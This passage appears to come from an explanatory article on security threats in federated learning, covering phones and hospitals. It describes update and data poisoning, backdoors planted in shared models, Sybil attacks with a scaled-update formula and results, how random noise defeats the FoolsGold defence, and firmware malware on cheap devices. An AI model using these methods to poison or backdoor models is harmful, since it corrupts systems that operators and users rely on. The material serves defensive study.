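# Untrusted participants in federated learning on phones and hospital servers

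## What is federated learning, and who controls each part of it?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data held by many separate owners, without gathering the data in one place. One organisation, the operator, runs a central server and sends out copies of the current model. Each participant, such as a phone or a hospital server, trains its copy on its own data and sends back the changes to the model. The operator combines these changes into an improved model and sends that out, often repeating the process for hundreds or thousands of rounds.

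The name comes from Google, where McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) proposed the method for phones in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. One of their examples was a keyboard that predicts the next word. The best training data for it is what people type, which includes passwords and private messages and reads quite unlike Wikipedia or other public text a company could use instead. Medicine has a similar difficulty. Boutros (2026), in *Eleven quick tips for Biomedical Federated Learning*, gives medical records as a classic case: there may be many patients in total, but their records are held in many separate health systems, and cost, privacy and regulation make pooling them difficult.

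### One round of federated averaging

A model of this kind is a long list of numbers called parameters. Training adjusts them, usually by stochastic gradient descent. The program takes a small batch of examples, calculates which way to move each parameter to reduce the model's error on the batch, moves them all a short distance, and repeats with the next batch. Federated averaging, an algorithm by McMahan and colleagues, spreads this work across many machines.

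A round begins with selection. The server picks a random set of participants, and each of these downloads the current model together with a program for training it. Local training follows: the participant's machine runs gradient descent on its own data, for as many passes as the operator has prescribed, and ends up with a slightly different model from the one it received. It uploads the difference, which is its update. The server then takes a weighted average of the updates and adds it to the old model:

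G_t = G_(t−1) + Σ w_i Δ_i

Here t numbers the rounds, and i numbers the participants in a round. G_(t−1) is the shared model at the start of round t, written as a list of parameters, and G_t is the shared model at the end. Participant i's update, Δ_i, is its parameters after local training minus the parameters it downloaded. Its weight, w_i, is n_i / n, where n_i is the number of training examples participant i holds and n is the total for all participants in the round. Σ means that the products w_i Δ_i are added up over all i.

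In the original version, participants returned their whole trained models, and the server averaged those. This gives the same result as averaging the updates. Because the averaging weights add up to 1, the average of the models G_(t−1) + Δ_i is G_(t−1) plus the average of the updates.

Suppose three participants hold 100, 300 and 600 examples, so their weights are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. If one parameter is currently 0.500 and their updates to it are +0.10, −0.02 and +0.04, the weighted sum is 0.010 − 0.006 + 0.024 = 0.028, and the server changes the parameter to 0.528. The server does the same for every other parameter.

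The operator cannot see the examples to count them, so each participant reports its own count, n_i. Some systems don't use this count. For example, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy*, gave every phone in a round the same weight.

Averaging works better when all participants start from the same model. McMahan and colleagues trained pairs of networks to recognise handwritten digits, each on its own 600 images, and then averaged each pair's parameters. The average was a bad model when the two networks had started from different random parameters, but when they had started from the same ones, it made markedly smaller errors on the full training set than either network did. Participants that share a starting model can therefore do a good deal of training between uploads, which cut the number of rounds by a factor of 10 to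 100 compared with having each participant take a single gradient step per round. The experiments assumed that everyone cooperates. The paper mentions participants that "send corrupted updates" only in a list of practical problems beyond its scope, and the averaging step does not check what an update contains.

### Phones and hospitals

*Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) names two kinds of federated learning, cross-device and cross-silo. In the cross-device setting, the participants are up to ten billion phones or other consumer devices. Each device will probably take part only once in training a given model, and the operator does not address devices individually. The operator can expect 5% or more of the devices in a round to drop out, for instance because somebody unplugs the phone. In the cross-silo setting, the participants are organisations,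 typically between 2 and 100. Each has a known identity, is almost always online and can take part in every round.

Gboard, Google's keyboard app, is a well-documented cross-device system. Xu and colleagues trained more than twenty language models for it, each for one task in one language and region, on populations they estimated at 0.8 million to 16.6 million devices. The models have 2.4 to 6.4 million parameters, small enough to train on a phone that is idle, charging and on an unmetered connection. Each round needs updates from at least 6,500 phones, so no phone's update has more than 1/6,500 of the weight. Daly, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward provably private learning from federated data*, counted 35.5 million devices that were available at some point during 38 days of training a Japanese model, but only 8.5 million of them contributed. Another 6.5 million received work but never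 finished it, and 20.5 million never received any.

The Cancer AI Alliance, a federation of four American cancer centres, is a current cross-silo example. One of its members, Fred Hutch (2026), describes eight pilot projects on the alliance's platform. In one, researchers want to predict which patients whose cancer has spread to the bones would benefit from early radiation. They work out the model's structure on Fred Hutch's records, then send the model to the other centres. Each centre trains it behind its own firewall on roughly 70% of its de-identified data and returns the parameters. The remaining 30% is used to test the result. The platform merges the parameters at a central location, and with four members, the average weight per centre is a quarter. Each centre installs the software on site and connects it to a central coordinating component, according to Dana-Farber, another member.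 The first dataset covers more than a million patients, and The ASCO Post's *AI as Collaborator in Cancer Research and in Clinical Care* reports plans to admit more institutions.

In both settings, the participants' data differ for innocent reasons. One person's typing is not typical of a whole country's. Hospitals code the same condition differently and leave different fields blank. ICT&health's *European hospitals test federated cardiology data platform* reports that the DataTools4Heart project is now facing this problem in tests on real cardiology records at seven European hospitals. The usual word for these differences is heterogeneity. Because of it, honest participants' updates differ too, so an unusual update is not in itself a sign of anything wrong.

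### Whose machine, whose software

The operator designs the whole round, but only part of it runs on machines that the operator owns.

| Step | Where it runs | Who can change the software: Gboard | Who can change the software: hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | Operator's server, though a phone checks for itself whether it is eligible | Google on the server; whoever controls the phone, for the eligibility check | Administrators of the central component |
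| Download | From the server to the participant | Google supplies the model and program; whoever controls the phone can alter its copy | The project supplies the model; the hospital's IT staff can alter their copy |
| Local training | Participant's machine | Google, through app updates; whoever controls the phone | The hospital's IT staff |
| Upload | From the participant to the server | Whoever controls the phone, until the update leaves it | The hospital's IT staff, until the update leaves |
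| Weighted average | Operator's server | Google | Administrators of the central component |

The person who controls a phone is usually its owner, who has no interest in tampering with a keyboard app. But an owner with enough skill can modify the app, and so can malicious software with deep enough access to the phone. The server receives only the numbers the phone computes. *Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024), a review by Google's own researchers, describes verifying which code runs on devices as "possible but difficult" for both 2017–2020 and 2021–2024. In a hospital, the IT department routinely administers the training server and could change its software without defeating any protection.

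Some of the operator's safeguards also run on the participant's side. After a phone takes part in training for Gboard, a timer on the phone keeps it from taking part again, usually for two to six days. The phone also scales down any update that is too large. Xu and colleagues therefore state that their privacy guarantee holds for "all well-behaved clients", where "client" means a participant.

Participants have had to trust the server. A phone's owner could opt out of training on Gboard or, with much effort, inspect the phone's software, but could not verify what Google's server did with the updates.

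### Terms for attacks and protections

A participant that wants to damage or steer the shared model has two means of doing so. Data poisoning corrupts the training data and leaves the training software alone: someone types the same false sentence into a keyboard thousands of times, or relabels a hospital's scans. The update is then a correct calculation from bad data. Update poisoning replaces the update itself. The participant ignores what the training program produced and sends a Δ_i of its own choosing, for which it needs control of the software. (Much of the literature says "model poisoning" instead.)

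An attacker can use either method to make the model less accurate in general (an untargeted attack) or to plant a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only on inputs the attacker has chosen. For example, a poisoned keyboard model might suggest one company's name whenever a user types a certain phrase, and make ordinary suggestions the rest of the time.

Most protections in use today were built to keep participants' data private from the operator. Secure aggregation is a cryptographic protocol that gives the server the sum of the updates without revealing any single one. It guards against an honest-but-curious server, one that follows the protocol but tries to learn what it can from what it receives. Xu and colleagues used it to train two of their Gboard models, and it made training notably slower.

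Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much the finished model can depend on any one participant's data. On Gboard, the phone first caps the size of its update Δ_i by multiplying it by min(1, C/‖Δ_i‖), where ‖Δ_i‖ is the update's length (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) and C is the cap. This shrinks any update longer than C to length C and leaves shorter ones unchanged. The server then adds random noise in proportion to C, enough to obscure any single phone's contribution. Xu and colleagues used noise with a standard deviation of seven times the cap and spread its effect over the thousands of phones in each round.

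A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a protected area of a processor that is meant to stop even the machine's owner from reading or changing its contents. Remote attestation is signed evidence from this hardware about which software it is running, which a remote party can check before sending it data or accepting its results.

### A definition that moved

The term "federated learning" originally applied to phones. In 2019, Avent and colleagues broadened it to include organisations but kept its central requirement: "Each client's raw data is stored locally and not exchanged or transferred". Under their definition, clients may send only narrow updates that the operator intends to combine immediately.

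Five years later Daly and colleagues proposed a definition without that condition. They wrote that a complete system should instead let participants "maintain full control over their data", including which programs may use the data and how far the results must be anonymised. They proposed the change because phones could train models of only about 10 to 20 million parameters, outsiders could not verify the server's privacy protections, and coordinating millions of unreliable devices constantly caused failures. They also said they did not want a hard line between what counts as federated learning and what does not.

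A system that uploads people's training examples does not meet the 2019 definition, however strong the encryption, but it can meet the 2024 definition if participants decide what happens to the examples afterwards. Google's 2026 redesign of Gboard training, in which phones upload encrypted training data for processing in TEEs on servers, is therefore federated learning only under the 2024 definition. It is reasonable to be a little wary of that definition, because the people who wrote it work for Google, which needed it. However, the 2019 definition specified only where the data stayed and gave participants no way to check what the operator did with their updates. Neither definition requires participants to contribute honestly. The 2024 paper does list, as a goal for later systems, that software on each side should verify the other's integrity through remote attestation. The cancer centres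 and the European cardiology hospitals still follow the 2019 definition, keeping patient records inside each institution and sending the model between them.

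## What changes when training leaves a single datacentre?

Companies train most large models in datacentres, using arithmetic similar to that of a federated round. Groups of processors each hold a copy of the model and work on different slices of the data. Each group calculates how the parameters should change, and the system averages the results before the next step. Avent and colleagues point out that a bad contribution can therefore enter the average in a datacentre too.

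The threat model changes when training moves to machines that somebody else administers. Physical distance matters less. Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes training on several groups of 8,960 chips each, spread over multiple datacentres. One company ran all the chips, held all the training data and coordinated the work from a single program. Avent and colleagues count a company's own regional datacentres among cross-silo participants if the company cannot bring their data together. But such a project faces much the same threats as a single datacentre, because one company still runs everything.

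### Three settings compared

Three rows in the table below come from a comparison by Avent and colleagues: access to the data, identity, and how often a machine takes part. The rows marked "derived" follow from who owns the machines and what the operator sends them.

| | Datacentre | Cross-silo (hospitals) | Cross-device (phones) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Administrator control (derived) | The operator | Each institution, over its own server | Whoever controls each phone |
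| Access to the training data | The operator; any machine can read any part | Each institution, for its own records | Each phone, for its own data |
| Known identity for each machine | Yes | Yes | No; the operator cannot address a particular phone |
| How often one machine takes part | Potentially every round | Potentially every round | Probably once per model |
| Access to the current model (derived) | The operator's own machines, throughout | Each institution, in every round it joins | Each phone, in the rounds it joins |
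| Rerunning work as a check (derived) | The operator can do it on another machine | Only the institution can do it, on its own server | Impractical |
| Options after finding a fault (derived) | Repeat the step, replace the machine, keep the data | Ask the institution to investigate, or exclude it and lose its data | Drop an update or a whole round; no means of repairing the phone |

The comparison dates from 2019, but most of it still holds. *Scalability and Performance Evaluation of Federated Learning Frameworks* (2026) describes cross-silo projects in the same terms. The 2019 figure for datacentres, typically 1 to 1,000 machines, is now far too low for the largest jobs. "Probably once" is approximate for phones, since Gboard's timer lets a phone return after a few days. The right-hand column also assumes that phones do the training themselves, as Gboard's did before Google's 2026 redesign.

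### Who could attack, and from where

Avent and colleagues classify possible attackers by the part of the system they can access. They count anyone with full administrative access to a participating machine as a participant, whether that person owns the machine or has broken into it. A participant can read everything the server sends to the machine, including the current model, and can tamper with the training. Someone with the same access to the server can read every message it receives in every round and can tamper with the averaging. An honest-but-curious attacker in either position reads this information but does not tamper with anything.

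Analysts and engineers work with the system's outputs, which may include several versions of a model from repeated training runs. The system's designers decide how much they receive. Outside users have only the finished model, but a keyboard model may be on hundreds of millions of devices. Someone who has partly compromised one of these devices can feed the model inputs and observe its outputs, and with full control they can also read its parameters.

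In a datacentre, one organisation employs the people who run the server and the training machines, and one security team can watch both. In federated learning, outsiders run the training machines. A phone's owner can be both a participant and a user, for example by helping to train a keyboard model and then using it.

Researchers who design protections have to decide whom to trust. *Combining Homomorphic Encryption and Differential Privacy in Federated Learning* (2026) assumes in its main analysis that participants may collude against others but that the server will not join them. Its reason is that large, heavily regulated organisations tend to run the servers, while participants are "possibly anonymous". An appendix considers a server that colludes but still follows the protocol. Avent and colleagues had similarly suggested that a well-known operator has a reputation to lose and may face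 legal trouble if caught cheating. These arguments suit phones better than hospitals, because a cancer centre is not anonymous and also has a reputation and regulators to worry about.

### What determines an attacker's power

Avent and colleagues describe an attacker's capabilities along five dimensions: attack vector, model inspection, participation rate, collusion and adaptability. To see how these capabilities change between settings, suppose an attacker wants a medical-imaging model to miss a certain kind of tumour.

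The attack vector is the route by which an attack enters. An outsider who targets a datacentre usually has to corrupt the data, for example by publishing or selling scans with false labels and hoping the operator collects them. To change an update, the outsider would have to break into the operator's machines. A hospital's administrators can corrupt the data or replace the update from the start. Replacing the update is at least as powerful as corrupting the data, because an attacker can always send whatever update the bad data would have produced. Avent and colleagues suspect that it is strictly more powerful but knew of no proof. They also point out that many more participants may be able to poison data than updates, especially on phones.

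Another vector is evasion, in which the attacker leaves training alone and alters the inputs to the finished model. This can happen wherever the model was trained, but federated learning makes it easier to prepare because participants have copies of the parameters to experiment on.

Model inspection means how much of the model the attacker can read. The person selling false scans to a datacentre can't see the parameters and can, at best, query the model after its release. A phone receives the real parameters, but its copy goes out of date once the round ends. A hospital that takes part in every round always has a current copy. Someone with many phones can nearly match this, because one of them will often be in the current round.

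Suppose each round draws 6,500 phones at random from a population of 10 million. A given phone then takes part in about one round in 1,540, so an attacker would need to control about 1,540 phones to have one in each round on average. If all phones count equally, that phone has only 1/6,500 of the weight. A single hospital in a federation of four takes part in every round, with an average weight of a quarter. This is why Avent and colleagues think that an attacker with one participant may be insignificant among phones but could have an enormous effect among organisations.

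Attackers can also collude, either by coordinating their updates within one round or by passing on what they have learned to later participants. Among hospitals, an attacker has to persuade or break into another known institution. Among phones, where the operator has no list of identities to check, one party can pose as many participants or use malicious software to take over many people's phones. An intruder with administrator rights over a whole datacentre already controls all the machines and doesn't need allies.

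Adaptability is whether attackers can change their plan once training has begun. The seller of false scans usually cannot, because they supply the data once, before training starts, and have to guess how much will be enough. A hostile hospital can send a poisoned update in round 20, download the new model in round 21 and test it on scans of the chosen tumour. The hospital can then send a stronger update if the model still finds the tumour, or a weaker one if accuracy on other scans has dropped enough for somebody to notice. The owner of a phone that takes part only once gains little from being able to adapt, unless other phones continue the attack.

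A hospital is therefore in a stronger technical position than a data supplier or the owner of one phone, but it is also much easier to identify afterwards.

### Crash faults and Byzantine faults

Participants can also do harm without intending to. A machine with a crash fault stops and sends nothing more, while one with a Byzantine fault keeps sending messages, which may contain anything. The term "Byzantine fault" covers both malfunction and malice.

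A crash is easy to notice and usually easy to handle. In the earlier example, three participants with weights of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 sent updates of +0.10, −0.02 and +0.04, which moved a parameter from 0.500 to 0.528. If the third participant crashes, the server can average the other two updates with weights of 0.25 and 0.75, which moves the parameter to 0.510. The model learns nothing from the third participant's data in that round, but the result is still a correctly weighted average of the other two updates.

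*Analyzing the Impact of Participant Failures in Cross-Silo Federated Learning* (2025) describes organisations as more reliable than phones, but a crash at one can do more damage. In the paper's example, one participant held 60% of the training data.

A Byzantine fault is harder to deal with. Computers store a number such as 0.04 as a value between 1 and 2 multiplied by a power of two, and a group of bits called the exponent records the power. *TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for the effect of a hardware fault that flips one of these bits. If the bits are numbered from zero, starting with the least significant, flipping bit j from 0 to 1 multiplies the number by 2^(2^j), and flipping it from 1 to 0 divides the number by the same amount.

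In the 16-bit format that the formula applies to, bit 2 of the exponent of 0.04 is 0. Flipping it multiplies the number by 2^4, or 16. If this happens to the third participant's update, the server receives +0.64 instead of +0.04, and the parameter moves to 0.888. Bit 7 is also 0, and flipping it multiplies the update by 2^128, which would ruin the model.

A hostile participant could send +0.64 on purpose, and nothing in the number would show whether it came from a fault or an attack. An honest hospital with very unusual patients might also send it. An attacker who wants to stay hidden will avoid extreme values anyway. As Avent and colleagues note, attackers who can read the model or other participants' updates may be able to match the usual size and spread of honest updates.

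A defence designed for random faults may do nothing against an attacker. Xia and colleagues protect one part of the calculation by running it twice on the same inputs and comparing the results. This catches random errors, which are very unlikely to occur twice in the same way, but someone who controls the software can return the same false result both times. A defence that works against a given number of Byzantine participants, however, will also work against the same number of broken machines.

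### What goes wrong inside a datacentre

Federated learning introduces some security and privacy problems that centralised training does not have, as Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues (2025) write in *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning*. Others, including sabotage, poisoned data and machines that return wrong answers, also occur in datacentres.

An employee with administrator rights, or an intruder who stole those rights, could alter the training code, the data or the finished parameters. Avent and colleagues observe that anyone who controls the machine that does the averaging can easily plant a backdoor or ruin the model, and they regard this threat as similar in federated and datacentre training. The datacentre is worse off in one respect, because a single administrator account may give access to all the data and all the machines, whereas a hospital's IT staff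 can reach only their own.

Datacentre operators also train on data that they did not write. The data for Gemini 2.5 included public web documents, code, images, audio and video, and anyone who can publish a web page can try to plant something in such a collection. Google filters the data and removes duplicates, which it can do because it holds the data. But Avent and colleagues cite work by Koh and colleagues, who found that many data-cleaning methods remained vulnerable to attackers who adapted their poisoned data to the method.

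The best-documented datacentre problem is silent data corruption, in which faulty hardware produces a wrong result without signalling an error and training continues with it. Meta (2025) reports about one such fault per thousand devices. Engineers had previously reduced the rate of random bit flips, caused by cosmic rays for example, to about one per million.

Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, measured the problem in language-model training at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. In 35 million hours of work by GPUs, the processors that do most AI training, they found 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs. Only three incidents caused a visible failure. At the overall rate, a job on 10,000 GPUs would have an incident about every eight days, which is close to Google's earlier estimate of one every week or two while training Gemini.

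Small errors in individual training steps can add up and change the model. In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) paired 15 faulty computers with healthy ones and gave each pair identical training work. They compared the gradients, the lists of numbers that determine how far each parameter moves in a step. The largest difference was 5.1% of the length of the correct gradient, and on most of the faulty computers it stayed below 2%. When these differences could build up from step to step, the models on the faulty computers still drifted to different parameters, although their measured error during initial training stayed similar. In later training on narrower tasks, the measured error suddenly jumped on some of the computers, and in some cases this ruined the model. An untargeted attack could have produced the same result as these accidental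 faults.

Such faults are hard to find even for a company that owns the hardware. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes ten ByteDance training runs that started from the same saved model on the same cluster. Six of them had sudden jumps in error, at different steps. Engineers usually suspect their own code first, and they have often spent days or weeks looking for bugs that were not there. The usual stress tests missed more than 60% of the defective GPUs.

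### Inspect, repeat, replace

Datacentre operators can still deal with these faults because they own the machines and hold the data. When the measurements from a training step look suspicious, Google's system immediately repeats the step. It then compares checksums, short fingerprints of intermediate results, to find the chip responsible.

During the Gemini 2.5 run, Google repeated about 0.25% of steps, and 6% of those repeats revealed hardware corruption, or roughly one step in 6,700. The other 94% found no hardware fault, so suspicious measurements alone would have been a very poor guide to corruption. The system identified faulty chips within a few minutes and excluded them, whereas finding one on earlier large runs could take many hours.

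Zheng and colleagues describe a ByteDance method that splits the cluster between two copies of the training job and gives both the same data. The engineers fix all random choices and the order of operations, so healthy machines must produce results that are identical to the last bit. Any difference points to a group of machines with a fault. Training resumes without that group within an hour, and the engineers then replay the work that exposed the fault to find the defective GPU.

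A federated operator can't repeat a participant's work in this way because it doesn't have the participant's data. It does have the starting model and the program, and it could prescribe the random choices. Hospitals often face legal limits on letting outsiders inspect patient records. A second hospital can't substitute for the first, because its patients differ and an honest calculation would give a different update. The first hospital could repeat the work itself, but the same administrators would control the machine, so a matching result would show only that they had been consistent. Having a phone repeat its own work is unrealistic, because the phone may be offline or may have deleted the examples, and the operator has no way to address it.

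Inspection is also harder. Secure aggregation, where an operator uses it, hides the individual updates. Without it, the operator can build up a record of each hospital's updates over many rounds, but a phone that takes part only once leaves no useful record. Such a record helped ByteDance, whose system issued six warnings about the same GPU over one month, although the diagnostic tools could not reproduce a fault, as Lei and colleagues report. Repeated anomalies are good grounds for suspecting a GPU because it receives comparable work every day, whereas a hospital's updates may look odd in every round simply because its patients are unusual.

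An operator that replaces a faulty GPU loses a processor but no data. At ByteDance, 13 of the 18 incidents fell in the first half of the monitoring period and five in the second, after engineers had begun removing faulty GPUs. When a federation excludes a hospital, it loses that hospital's patients from the training data, and these may be patients that other members lack. Losing one phone makes almost no difference. But an operator that cannot tell which phone caused the trouble cannot exclude it, and the next round will bring in thousands of others that the operator knows just as little about.

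In all three settings, the operator still decides whether to release the model. Avent and colleagues describe the usual sequence for phones. Engineers test candidate models on standard datasets and on devices that took no part in the training. They then check the chosen model by hand, compare it with the previous version on some users' devices, and release it in stages so that they can withdraw it before a problem reaches many people. These checks should reveal a general loss of accuracy but are much less likely to reveal a backdoor, because the testers would have to try the attacker's chosen inputs by chance.

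## Why might a phone work against the operator?

Most phones in a training round belong to people who don't know the round is taking place and would gain nothing by disturbing it. But people other than the owner may also control a phone. Criminals may have put malware on it, the manufacturer may have done so before selling it, or a supplier may have hidden something in the firmware, the built-in software that starts and runs the device. The author of another app on the phone has some influence too, and some "phones" may be programs imitating phones on a computer.

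These parties differ in what they can alter. Some can alter only the data that the phone learns from, and others can alter the training software as well. Some can also falsify identity, meaning which devices, and how many, the operator believes it is dealing with. For a keyboard app, the possibilities are roughly these:

| Party | Training data | Training software | Identity | Possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
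| Owner | Yes, by typing | Only by modifying the app or the phone | Only with extra devices or a modified app | Suggestions that favour a business or a cause; a prank or protest |
| Criminals with malware on the phone | Yes, with deep enough access | Yes, with deep enough access | Many real phones acting as one | Payment from someone who wants the model changed |
| Manufacturer or firmware supplier | Yes | Yes, from the first time the phone starts | Potentially every device it ships | Extra income on cheap hardware |
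| Author of another app | Indirectly, through what people type | Not without a security flaw | No | Promotion of a product or message |
| Someone running imitation phones | Yes, by inventing it | Yes | As many phones as the operator's checks let through | A large share of the average at low cost |

### Owners and other apps

A phone's owner can poison a keyboard model's training data without any technical skill, because the model learns to predict each word from the words before it, and the owner types all of them. Replacing the update the phone sends requires an altered app, which could also ignore Gboard's timer between training rounds.

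A restaurant owner might want Gboard to suggest the restaurant's name, but one phone has too little weight in a training round to make that happen. Trying makes sense only for someone who can get many other phones to take part.

The developer of another app may have millions of users but much less access to each phone. Android keeps apps separate, so a weather app cannot normally read the keyboard's memory or change its training program. Another app could still influence the training data, for example if a game rewarded players for typing a slogan.

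Security flaws can weaken this separation, especially on cheap phones. *Security Evaluation of Android apps in budget African Mobile Devices* (2025) examined 1,544 preinstalled app packages from seven phones and found that 249 (16%) exposed critical components and 145 (9%) disclosed sensitive data. Preinstalled apps often have more privileges than apps the owner downloads, so if one leaves a component open to other apps, an ordinary app may be able to use it to do things that Android would otherwise forbid. The study analysed the apps' code for weaknesses and did not look for actual attacks.

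### Malware from the factory

Criminals and manufacturers have much deeper access, and two cases from late 2026 show how they use it. The larger is XCPE, a botnet (a network of devices that somebody secretly controls remotely) of more than 1.3 million Android TV set-top boxes. Google's *Shutting the Door on the XCPE Botnet* (2026) concludes with "high confidence" that Videostrong Technology, a manufacturer of Android devices, built the hidden access into the boxes and ran the botnet for profit. Security researchers call such access a backdoor, but it is unrelated to a backdoor in a model.

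Videostrong sold access to criminal groups, which loaded their own programs onto the boxes. Some ran advertisements that advertisers paid for but nobody saw. Others routed strangers' internet traffic through the owners' home connections, which disguised its origin. Zorz (2026) reports in *Google disrupts XCPE botnet, bans the company behind it* that the programs also stole account details, and that the people in control could take live screenshots, inject keystrokes and run commands. The main component ran with system privileges and reinstalled itself from a protected part of the storage after a restart. It also switched off Play Protect, Android's malware scanner.

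Google requires manufacturers to pass security tests, but Videostrong evaded them by loading the malicious software just after a buyer first started the device, according to Krebs (2026) in *Tech Firms Dismantle Botnet That Turned 1.3M TV Boxes Into Proxies*. Google says it has since closed this gap. An earlier botnet, BadBox 2.0, infected over 10 million devices, but those were uncertified and lacked Google's security protections, according to the company's *We’re taking legal action against the BadBox 2.0 botnet* (2025).

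The size of XCPE is uncertain. Ben Brundage, whose company Synthient took part in the investigation, told Krebs that 1.3 million was "highly conservative". Google also expects its action to cut criminals off from at least 10 million other devices, but Videostrong's customers had infected those by other routes. Nearly all the XCPE devices were TV boxes, though the researchers also found the malware on some telehealth devices, karaoke machines and digital signs. Possibly none of the XCPE devices would be eligible to train a phone keyboard.

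The second case did involve phones. In October 2026 the security company Bitdefender described Midnight Mimosa, malware in the firmware of cheap Android phones. Over about two years, Bitdefender observed it on thousands of devices in more than 150 countries, most often in Mexico, France and Italy. *Some cheap Android phones are shipping with malware baked in* (Oberoi, 2026) lists the Doogee S200 X and the Cubot KingKong X among the affected models, along with counterfeit Samsung and Apple phones. Owners can remove the malware only by repairing the firmware or disabling it with a developer tool, which few of them would know how to do.

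Midnight Mimosa has system privileges too. It can install and delete apps, grant them permissions, and download and run new code without asking the owner. Its main use was advertising fraud. Antoniuk (2026), in *Thousands of cheap Android phones shipped with ad-fraud malware*, reports that it installed at least 32 apps disguised as weather, note-taking and similar tools, which displayed real advertisements in invisible windows. Bitdefender also found 13 apps on Google Play with the same fraud code. These apps did what they claimed to do and had no system privileges, so they could show unwanted advertisements but not take over the phone.

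Nobody has established who put Midnight Mimosa on the phones. It could have been the manufacturer, a company that assembled the firmware, or a logistics firm. Bitdefender's researchers think the low prices may explain the motive, since a seller can recover money on a cheap phone if they "load it with software that earns afterwards". TechRadar's *Millions of Android phones are shipping with malware already installed* summarises a similar, earlier explanation from researchers at Trend Micro, another security company. Competition had pushed the price of firmware so low that suppliers could no longer charge for it, and some added hidden "silent plugins" to earn money another way.

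A third piece of malware, Keenadu, can reach the training program itself from the device's firmware. Researchers found it in February 2026 on tablets from several brands, according to Android Authority's *Multiple brands of Android tablets shipped with built-in malware* (2026). Keenadu inserts itself into Zygote, the process from which Android starts every app, so each app on the device has a copy of the malware in its memory, as Sophos' *Android devices ship with firmware-level malware* explains. If one of those apps trains a federated model, the malware could change the examples, the calculation or the finished update. Google told Android Authority that Play Protect blocks known versions of Keenadu.

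None of these reports mentions federated learning. Advertising fraud earns money for every fake view, but a poisoned keyboard model earns nothing unless somebody will pay for a particular change. An attacker would also have to write new code for the specific training program. But Videostrong was already renting out its access, so someone who wanted to poison a model might not have to infect any devices.

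### One attacker, many participants

An attacker can also pose as many participants, which is called a Sybil attack. This works because federated averaging gives influence to each participant that the operator accepts. *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (2018) points out that, when all participants count equally, an attacker with enough fake participants can outweigh any number of honest ones. Weighting participants by the number of examples they report does not solve the problem, since a participant could exaggerate that number.

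*Fake or Compromised?* (Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr, 2024) describes two versions of this threat that researchers have studied. A compromised participant is a real phone that an attacker has taken over, with its owner's data still on it. A fake participant has no real user or data. Work on compromised participants usually assumes that the attacker controls less than 1% of all participants, while work on fake ones assumes more than 10%.

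Fake participants are cheaper, because free emulators imitate Android phones in software and one computer can run several at once. The attacker has administrator rights over every emulated phone and does not have to get past anyone's security. A botnet can also supply fake participants. In an example by Mozaffari and colleagues, only 1% of the hijacked devices have the app that takes part in training, so the attacker installs it on others and fills them with synthetic data. XCPE's TV boxes could at most have been fake participants of this kind, and only if the operator had accepted them as phones.

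What fake participants lack is knowledge of what honest updates look like. A simple attack works without it. The attacker picks a useless model with random parameters, G′, and every fake participant sends the update

Δ = λ(G′ − G_(t−1))

where G_(t−1) is the current shared model and λ is a number that makes the update larger. Suppose the fakes have a tenth of the total weight and λ is 10. Plain averaging then moves the shared model all the way to G′, apart from whatever the honest updates add.

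A server that limits extreme updates weakens this attack, but an attacker with some real data can calculate an honest update and then shift it in a harmful direction as far as the server's rule allows. Mozaffari and colleagues proposed a hybrid attack in which the attacker compromises a few real participants, trains an image generator on their data, and gives the generated images to a large number of fake participants.

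They tested all three attacks on a model that sorts small photographs into ten classes. The photographs were spread over 1,000 participants, and the server picked 25 at random in each of 2,000 rounds. For every parameter, it took the median of the updates, which is less sensitive to extreme values than the average. In each test, the attacker controlled 20% of all participants:

| Attack | Participants the attacker controlled | Model's best accuracy |
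|---|---|---|
| Fake only | 251 fake | 32.78% |
| Hybrid | 1 compromised, 249 fake | 13.29% |
| Hybrid | 5 compromised, 244 fake | 11.49% |
| Compromised only | 200 compromised | 10.61% |

Random guessing would score 10%. One compromised participant was therefore enough to make the fakes nearly as destructive as 200 hijacked devices, although its data contained nothing from three of the ten classes and only one picture of an aeroplane. Adding one compromised participant helped the attacker less when the attacker controlled 10% of participants and the server instead capped the length of each update at 0.5. Accuracy was 52.52% with fakes only, 49.46% in the hybrid attack with one compromised participant, and 41.73% with 100 compromised ones.

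How easily an attacker can add fake participants depends on who the operator is. Mozaffari and colleagues say that nobody could inject them on a large scale into Gboard or Apple's Siri, which have protections against Sybils, but that smaller applications built on third-party software may be vulnerable. *XFED* (2026) likewise describes emulated participants as cheap to multiply but says that verification, which includes checks that a device is genuine and unmodified, can limit them. *XFED* also says that attacks that depend on many hijacked devices are usually coordinated by a central server and can fail if somebody disables it. Google stopped XCPE this way.

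An operator that cannot keep Sybils out might try to recognise them by their similarity. *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* proposed FoolsGold, which reduces the weight of participants whose updates are unusually alike. The idea is that one attacker's Sybils all push towards the same goal, while honest participants have different data. *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records* (2026) tested FoolsGold with hospitals as the honest participants. When the Sybils sent matching updates, FoolsGold gave them a weight of zero, and the model performed as well as it did without an attack, even with Sybils making up 60% of participants.

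The attacker then added separate random noise to each Sybil's update. This made the Sybils less similar to one another than the hospitals were, because the hospitals' updates all reflected the same clinical patterns. As a result, FoolsGold reduced the weight of the hospitals instead of the Sybils. The paper proposes admitting only participants with a verified identity. That suits hospitals, but operators of phone systems have deliberately avoided tracking individual devices.

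### Users who coordinate openly

Many real people can also work together to change a model, without malware or fake phones. Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023) worked out how many it would take in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*. In their main example, freelancers on a job platform want its model to recognise them as having a particular skill. They all add the same inconspicuous signal to their résumés, such as a rare character, and label these résumés with that skill. They succeed if the finished model assigns the skill to any résumé containing the signal.

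Suppose a fraction α of the population joins in, and the platform's model always picks the most probable label according to the data it received. The success rate, S, is then at least

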